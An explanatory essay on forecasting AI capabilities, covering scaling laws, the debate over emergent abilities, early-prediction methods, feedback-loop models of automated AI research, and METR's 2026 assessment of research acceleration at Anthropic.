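Developers measure a model's prediction error as its loss. The loss on each fragment of text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that fragment when predicting what came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30. Developers report the average loss over a large amount of text.

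A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers use more compute, more data or larger models. A common form is a power law plus a constant:

loss = *L*₀ + *k* × *C*^(−α)

*C* is training compute. *L*₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate *L*₀, *k* and α from small models, then use them to calculate the loss of a larger one. The table uses invented values, with *L*₀ = 1.7, *k* = 1 and α = 0.1.

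| Training compute | Part of the loss that can still fall | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10 units | 0.79 | 2.49 |
| 100 units | 0.63 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 units | 0.50 | 2.20 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss that can still be eliminated, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Another version of the scaling law has separate terms for the number of weights and the amount of training data. A small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less can take the same compute to train but end up with different losses.

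These laws have a strong record of predicting loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that a curve fitted to much smaller models accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested a fitted law on a run with eight times the compute of the largest model used for the fit, and the loss was on or slightly below the predicted curve.

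But a low average loss doesn't guarantee any particular ability. Arithmetic makes up a tiny fraction of ordinary text, so a model could learn to subtract without a visible change in its average loss. OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. But the method requires several smaller models that sometimes solve the problems, and the abilities that might appear suddenly are the ones small models almost always lack.

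GPT-4 also reversed a trend on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they grew, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from small models. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² calculations, in a model with 13 billion weights. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about five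 times as much compute on the same problems, so the threshold does not depend on the task alone.

A model's failure at a task can also be misleading. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, which had a similar basic design but about three times as many weights and far more training compute.

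Wei and colleagues also included techniques that work only on large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10²³ calculations or more. A researcher who had tried it only on small models would reasonably have given up on it.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors on different steps are independent. If the test gives credit only when every step is right:

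chance of full success = *pⁿ*

| Accuracy on each step | Full success on ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a question takes ten independent steps, raising the accuracy on each step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of getting them all right from 11% to 60%. A model with 50% accuracy per step would usually score zero on a test of 100 such questions, even though it gets half of the steps right. Small models can therefore improve a great deal while their test scores stay at zero.

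Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, the same outputs improved smoothly as the models grew. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

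They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules, multiple choice or an exact match with the correct answer. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiment, because the share would also be high if most of the tasks used those two rules. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that strict scoring might hide gradual progress, and found that loss on six of the tasks improved in small models while the scores stayed flat. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong.

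### What the reply leaves standing

People often need the whole answer to be right. A tax calculation with one wrong step gives the wrong tax, and a program with one wrong line may not run. For these users the strict score is the relevant one, and a rise from 11% to 60% makes the model much more useful. This is a threshold crossing, in which accuracy on each step rises steadily but the model's usefulness changes sharply.

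The formula makes such a crossing predictable in principle, but only with a precise forecast of per-step accuracy. If a forecaster expects 93% accuracy per step and the model reaches 97%, its chance of getting all ten steps right will be 74% instead of 48%. Errors also aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. One early mistake can spoil the steps after it, while a model that checks its work can recover and do better than the formula predicts.

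Some jumps also remain when researchers replace all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones. Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that every emergent ability was an illusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of later work, concludes that the choice of metric explains some cases but not all.

Chance in training may explain part of the remainder. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared models of several sizes, with ten versions at each size that differed in the random numbers used to start training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some versions learned this and others never did, while all ten learned it at both 160 million and 410 million weights. Versions also learned it at different points in training, although larger models learned it earlier on average.

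*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models trained to add numbers also split into distinct clusters of good and bad performers, even under a continuous measure of error. A graph with only one model at each size could therefore show a sudden jump when the chance of learning the ability rises gradually. A forecaster might predict that chance well and still be wrong about a particular run, which matters because developers rarely train their largest model many times.

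### Scoring small models more finely

If small models have slight abilities that ordinary tests miss, a more sensitive test should reveal them. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt each problem repeatedly until it passed an automatic check once or twice, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. A model that first passes on attempt 20,000 gets 0.005%, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly give it zero.

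They then fitted a curve to the success rates of a series of models:

success rate = e^(−*c* × *N*^(−α))

*N* is the number of weights, and *c* and α come from the fit. The formula follows from a scaling law for loss and the requirement that every fragment of the answer be right. Hu and colleagues used models with as few as 30 million weights to predict the HumanEval score of a 2.4-billion-weight model before training it, and reported a deviation of only 0.05%.

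The method works only if answers can be checked automatically and guesses almost never succeed. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25%, which hides slight improvements. On some tasks, success also rose faster than the formula allows. Repeated attempts revealed early progress on those tasks, but the standard curve would still have underestimated how often larger models succeed.

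*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the questions easier instead. The researchers gave models varying amounts of information that the test normally withholds, so that even weak models solved some problems, and found that accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help. They fitted a law to models trained with at most 10²⁰ calculations and used it to predict the unaided score of a model trained with 10²³. That model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the prediction was within 3 percentage points. A standard law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² calculations reduced the error only to 12 points. The result is impressive for a prediction across a thousandfold increase in compute, but it comes from one benchmark.

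### Loss thresholds

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues asked whether abilities appear at a particular loss, regardless of model size. They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions.

Models with the same loss performed about equally well, even when they differed greatly in size. On eight of the question sets, performance improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which covered examinations and mathematical word problems in both languages, models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the two examination sets, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with continuous measures, including the probability a model gave the correct option, and found the same turning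 point.

A forecaster can combine a threshold like this with a scaling law. In the invented example above, a developer with 1 unit of compute has a loss of 2.70 and would need 1,000 units to reach 2.20. This estimate is very sensitive to the threshold. If the ability appeared at 2.30 instead, the developer would need about 165 units, and at 2.10, about 9,500.

A more basic problem is that the method can't predict an ability that no model has yet shown, because researchers find the threshold by watching a model cross it. It can help a developer predict when another model will gain a known ability, but only if both models were trained on similar text and split it into fragments in a similar way, since their losses are otherwise not directly comparable.

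### Revealing an ability early by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, dealt with the case in which every available model still fails. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models than usual, and that more examples shift this point further. Their method uses the shift to work backwards:

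1. Take saved versions of a small model from different stages of its pre-training, each with a known loss.
2. Fine-tune each version on different amounts of data from the task.
3. For each amount of data, find the loss at which performance starts to rise above guessing.
4. Fit a curve to these turning points and extend it down to the handful of examples that a user might include in a prompt.

The result is the loss at which a model should gain the ability without fine-tuning, with a range of uncertainty. Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to versions of a model with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the stronger versions of the small model to see how early they could make a successful prediction. The last column converts their results into time, using Bengio and colleagues' estimate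 that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

| Benchmark | Compute needed for the ability ÷ compute of the strongest model used | Approximate warning time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (examination questions) | 4.3 | 11 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 | 5 months |

A warning of 10 months would be useful to a safety team, but these figures may be optimistic. On GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed, although the predictions on either side of it succeeded. An error of 0.1 in the loss can also matter a lot, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In another experiment, on difficult programming problems, the predicted turning point was 0.15 below the loss of the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights. Reaching it would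 have taken a model with about 325 billion weights. Nobody has trained that model, so the prediction is untested.

Snell and colleagues also chose benchmarks on which larger models already succeeded, so their results don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. They suspect that fine-tuning on one task may be less informative about agents, which have to combine many skills.

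### Patterns across public models

Forecasters can use existing models instead of training their own. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills. They reduced these results to a few underlying scores, much as ECI reduces many benchmarks to one number. Three underlying scores accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%.

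Within each family, these underlying scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict results on a harder task from the underlying scores. They fitted it on 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones.

Performance on four tasks from the original list of emergent abilities followed smooth curves that could be predicted from weaker models alone. The older studies had tested so few models that a steep but continuous rise could look like a jump. In another test, the method accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of much weaker models. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 new models, including one with 405 billion weights. The predictions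 held up well. This is better evidence than a fit to old data because nobody could adjust the curves to suit the new results.

However, the inputs to the GPT-4 prediction included GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, which are available only after training. To predict an untrained model's performance, a forecaster must first estimate its underlying scores from its compute, which requires earlier models from the same family. The method is therefore best for predicting a model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheaper ones.

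### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Predictions that work on chosen examples may fail on a broader set. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate.

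Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. Two research groups had tested models on CommonsenseQA with different numbers of answer options, among other differences. One found a clean trend, while the other found that performance rose and fell. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training data looked better. Lourie and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to check each scaling law for each task and set-up, but not that prediction is hopeless.

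*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines a problem with predicting scores on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 30%. It gets the question right if the other three options receive 25%, 25% and 20%, but wrong if one of them receives 40%. Predicting the score therefore also requires predicting how the model spreads its probability over the wrong answers, which the average loss does not measure.

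Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that a simple law relating training compute directly to benchmark accuracy fitted well. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicted other models' accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. The network uses a model's earlier scores as an input, and predicting how a series of results will continue is easier than predicting an ability before there is any sign of it. The average error can also be low even when the error on an important task is large.

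Some abilities may be detectable inside a network before they affect its answers. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when certain abilities would emerge in a particular training run by checking when the internal mechanisms they depend on appeared. In one experiment, Howe deliberately prevented the ability from developing in ten runs. A simple rule based on one early sign gave a false alarm in all ten, while a stricter rule that combined signs gave none. The approach addresses the variation between runs, but so far only for small models and abilities whose mechanisms researchers already understand.

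### What these methods miss

Most of these methods predict a model's ability from its pre-training compute, size or loss. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can substantially shift performance on a task while pre-training compute stays the same. Bengio and colleagues give the example of s1, a model whose results on competition mathematics and difficult science questions rose substantially when it used more compute to reason about each answer.

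A forecaster can sometimes predict how well a known technique will work on larger models. Ruan and colleagues did this for chain-of-thought prompting, using results from weaker models with and without it. Such results can't be collected until the technique has been invented. For the same reason, forecasters could not have used a scaling law fitted to the models of early 2024 to predict the acceleration that came with reasoning models, which were trained with a new method.

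Tools and surrounding software cause similar forecasting errors. A forecast that exactly matched GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with the standard harness at maximum effort would still have been 36 points too low for the same model with OpenAI's memory management.

All the methods also require choosing a task in advance. Wei and colleagues noted that developers probably don't know all the tasks their models can do. A safety team can fine-tune a small model on a test of writing malicious software, for instance, but not on a test for a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of.

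Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree about how unpredictable sudden abilities are, and that researchers can't yet tell whether the new methods will make them easier to forecast. As an example, they note that models became sharply better at adding large numbers when users told them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually with size. The strongest forecasts, such as the GSM8K prediction from hinted tests, show that a score near zero doesn't always prevent forecasting when the task and training method stay the same. These forecasts give much less reason for confidence about models that will be trained in new ways or connected to new tools, as most leading models now are.

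## Forecasting a jump caused by AI speeding up AI research

The methods described so far take the pace of research as given, but that pace could change if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Better algorithms would make AI systems more capable, and those systems would find further improvements faster. This software feedback loop is a common reason for expecting a very large jump. The loop wouldn't need new chips, because existing data centres would run the better software. By late 2026, people could also try to measure it, since AI was already speeding up research inside the companies that build it.

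### The feedback equation

The simplest model of the loop has two quantities. *S* is the level of software, measured by how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. *R* is all the research done so far. The model first assumes that software improves with accumulated research:

*S* = *R*ʳ

The exponent *r* measures how much a given amount of research improves the software. The model also assumes that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to *S*, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers if software becomes twice as efficient.

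To double *S*, the researchers have to multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one. By then the researchers also work twice as fast, so the time per doubling changes by this factor:

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but the research runs twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long. With *r* = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes six months.

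| Time needed | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd doubling | 5.3 months | 6 months | 8.1 months |
| 5th doubling | 3.8 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| 10th doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 87 months |
| First ten together | 3.1 years | 5 years | 27 years |

When *r* = 1, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, so software improves at a constant exponential rate. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down, but never stops, if *r* is below 1.

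The equation already accounts for the common objection that ideas get harder to find, because every doubling takes more research than the last at any value of *r*. The loop can sustain an acceleration by itself only if the researchers' speed grows faster than the difficulty. With *r* below 1 it can't, but AI progress wouldn't necessarily stall in practice, since companies keep buying chips.

With *r* = 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. They expect frictions in any real system to bend the curve into an S-shape well before it reaches infinity, but nobody knows where the bend would come for automated AI research. The equation is therefore more useful for forecasting the first few doublings than for forecasting where growth ends.

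To estimate *r*, researchers compare past growth in research effort with past gains in efficiency. Both are hard to measure, and a small error can move the result across 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top it takes 0.6 times as long. Because the range includes values on both sides of 1, the historical record isn't enough to tell whether the loop would accelerate. They also let *r* fall as software approaches its physical limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

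### Limited compute for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes five days of programming and five days of waiting for an experiment to run. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 days instead of 10, so it speeds up by a factor of only about 1.8. Even if the programming took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

A gentler version of the objection allows extra labour to make up for scarce compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully:

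research speed = (AI labour)^*a* × (experiment compute)^(1 − *a*)

If the stock of chips is fixed and AI labour is proportional to *S*, research speed grows only as *S*^*a*, and the factor for each doubling becomes 2^(1/*r* − *a*). Progress then accelerates only if *r* is greater than 1/*a*. If labour and compute matter equally, *a* is 0.5 and *r* has to exceed 2. With *r* = 1.2, which produced an explosion in the earlier case, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last.

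The main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a developer can train a test model with half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many tests. If the compute needed per experiment fell exactly as fast as software improved, the original equation would hold again. But some algorithmic gains depend on the size of the training run, so researchers can't test everything on small models. Estimates of *r* are comparable only if they treat experiment compute the same way.

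### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project uses for its forecasts, adds human researchers, training time and growing compute to the basic loop. The model has three stages.

The first stage, the automation of coding, ends with Automated Coder, the point at which the leading company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate the capability this requires. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged two serious weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the trend, with different shapes potentially giving very different dates.

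The August version added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on ECI. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the model tracks uplift minus 1. A simplified version needs only three numbers:

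months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts Automated Coder in spring 2028.

All three numbers are judgement calls. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 for the current uplift lies between the 1.04 to 1.2 that METR found in an experiment and the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. METR thought its result was too low, because programmers who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part. If the current uplift were 1.2, the date would move to about spring 2029.

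The doubling time is also uncertain. Reported uplift at Anthropic went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. They acknowledge that staff may exaggerate but argue that a constant exaggeration wouldn't create a trend. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey, so the bias may not have been constant.

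The full model also has to allow for the possibility that AI masters most coding tasks early but takes years to learn the rest, which would delay Automated Coder until AI learned the last important ones. The model treats the share of automated tasks as an S-shaped curve, and one setting determines how long the curve's upper tail is. The forecasters assume that AI will eventually do every coding task, which rules out a permanent human bottleneck.

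In the second stage, AI automates "research taste", the forecasters' term for the ability to choose experiments that are worth running. This is the main answer to the compute objection in the model, because better choices produce more progress from the same chips. One input is how quickly AI's taste improves as models become more capable. Kokotajlo set this slope at 3, while Eli Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing early results from a new test of research taste. Another input is the multiplier between typical human researchers and the best ones, which all the forecasters put at around 4.

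This stage ends at the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone. A company reaches it when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The third stage is takeoff, in which automated research advances AI to TED-AI, which matches the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to ASI. The August version simulates training runs explicitly. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, because a company that discovers a better algorithm doesn't get a better model until it has trained one. The forecasting model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, which would speed up takeoff.

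The output is a probability distribution over dates, assuming that developers go as fast as technically feasible. Each forecaster then adjusts it by hand. For example, Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of reaching Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60% to allow for unknown problems. He also gave a 25% chance that some hidden bottleneck would make takeoff last at least six months.

Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave almost the same date. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters admit they may have been biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the simplified model's results before setting his uplift numbers.

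### Revisions from April to August

When the model came out around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The largest technical change was a shorter doubling time for time horizons. Both forecasters had used a median of 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now uses 4 and Lifland 4.5, partly because METR's new task suite showed faster growth and partly because new models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80%-success time horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one.

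Some of this revision may have come from METR's new scale. Costa found that the same progress looks about a fifth faster on the new task suite than on the old one. A forecaster who adopts the faster growth should also convert the required time horizon to the new scale, which would normally raise it. Kokotajlo instead lowered it for an unrelated reason. The April update also had other grounds, including rapid growth in sales of Anthropic's coding tool.

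In the August revision, the new methods mostly agreed with the old one, and dates became only slightly earlier. The forecasters also compared events with *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, which would put Automated Coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast one month earlier in response.

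In all of these revisions, the forecasters inferred the strength of the feedback loop from coding speed, revenue and surveys, not from a direct measurement. Less than three months later, they had an estimate of the acceleration at one company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff examined research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed around fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't ask to try them itself.

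METR took no payment for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the information could help other developers go faster. The removed material includes intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

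Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of ECI, called AECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

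That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about the spread of task difficulty. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Its other possible explanation was that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own scores would be the better guide. There isn't enough public evidence to settle this. An outside analysis of Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, had raised nearly the opposite concern,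 that Anthropic might optimise heavily for its internal benchmarks and so inflate its own index.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a level jump, meaning a single step up at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models continued along a steeper line, which is better evidence of a faster trend, and including them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who see only released models will therefore tend to recognise a faster trend late.

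### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can speed up for reasons unrelated to the feedback loop, such as hiring more people. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

This guess is much less secure than the benchmark trend. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try many more ideas. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions. So if the feedback loop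 was operating, AI was driving it by helping human researchers rather than replacing them.

Employees reported much larger gains in their own work. In informal October polls, where staff voted with emoji reactions, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Other internal measures have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

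A twelvefold gain in personal speed doesn't necessarily conflict with a twofold gain in overall progress. Cotra (2026) explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on algorithms and on training compute. If each supplies half of ordinary progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
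2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiment compute. If both matter equally and experiment compute doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the gain, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the labour gain needed to maintain it might be about 10 times.

The result is close to what the staff reported, but it is very sensitive to the second step. If labour had a weight of one third instead of one half, researchers would need the cube of the gain, up to 27 times. A gain that large seems implausible, so if compute is a strong bottleneck, then probably either AI's share of the acceleration is smaller than METR guessed or progress hasn't doubled.

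Some researchers had already rejected much smaller labour gains. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Taken literally, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would mean AI assistance was as valuable as letting every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood considered this very unlikely. METR's later finding makes a large gain more plausible, but it doesn't show that the polls measured it correctly.

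The benchmark evidence may also overstate gains in research. AECI mainly covers tasks with clear answers, and a system can improve greatly at these without getting much better at deciding which question to study next. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but left out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks.

### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

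The factor of two matters for policy because Anthropic wrote it into its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. In Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to compute or other inputs.

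Anthropic had long maintained that it was below this level. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February case and found the conclusion inadequately supported. Among other problems, Anthropic relied on a small staff survey with vague questions.

In August, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's report was less reassuring, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup of more than twofold seemed plausible.

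Brinsa also reports that in METR's own calculation from the private data, one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because the public wording placed Anthropic clearly below two when the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is high. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment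 that the company had already crossed it.

Cotra may well be right, but the published ratio of 1.9 doesn't prove it. METR compared recent progress with an average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. A faster baseline would lower the ratio. METR also noted that the acceleration could be smaller than it appears because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so the company could cross the threshold before the measured rate reaches 2.

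### The November forecasts

METR's assessment came out on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, about the speedup that would result if AI caused 80% of a 90% gain.

Even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. But Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's assessment, so some of the evidence was already available.

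Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Using several methods, all the forecasters now expected SAR to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
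| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple takeoff model | 2027, if the software loop sustains itself |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method runs the model many times with different inputs and keeps only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. These runs usually have AI with better research taste than the forecasters had assumed, which explains the very early date. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 by November is slower growth than in most of those runs.

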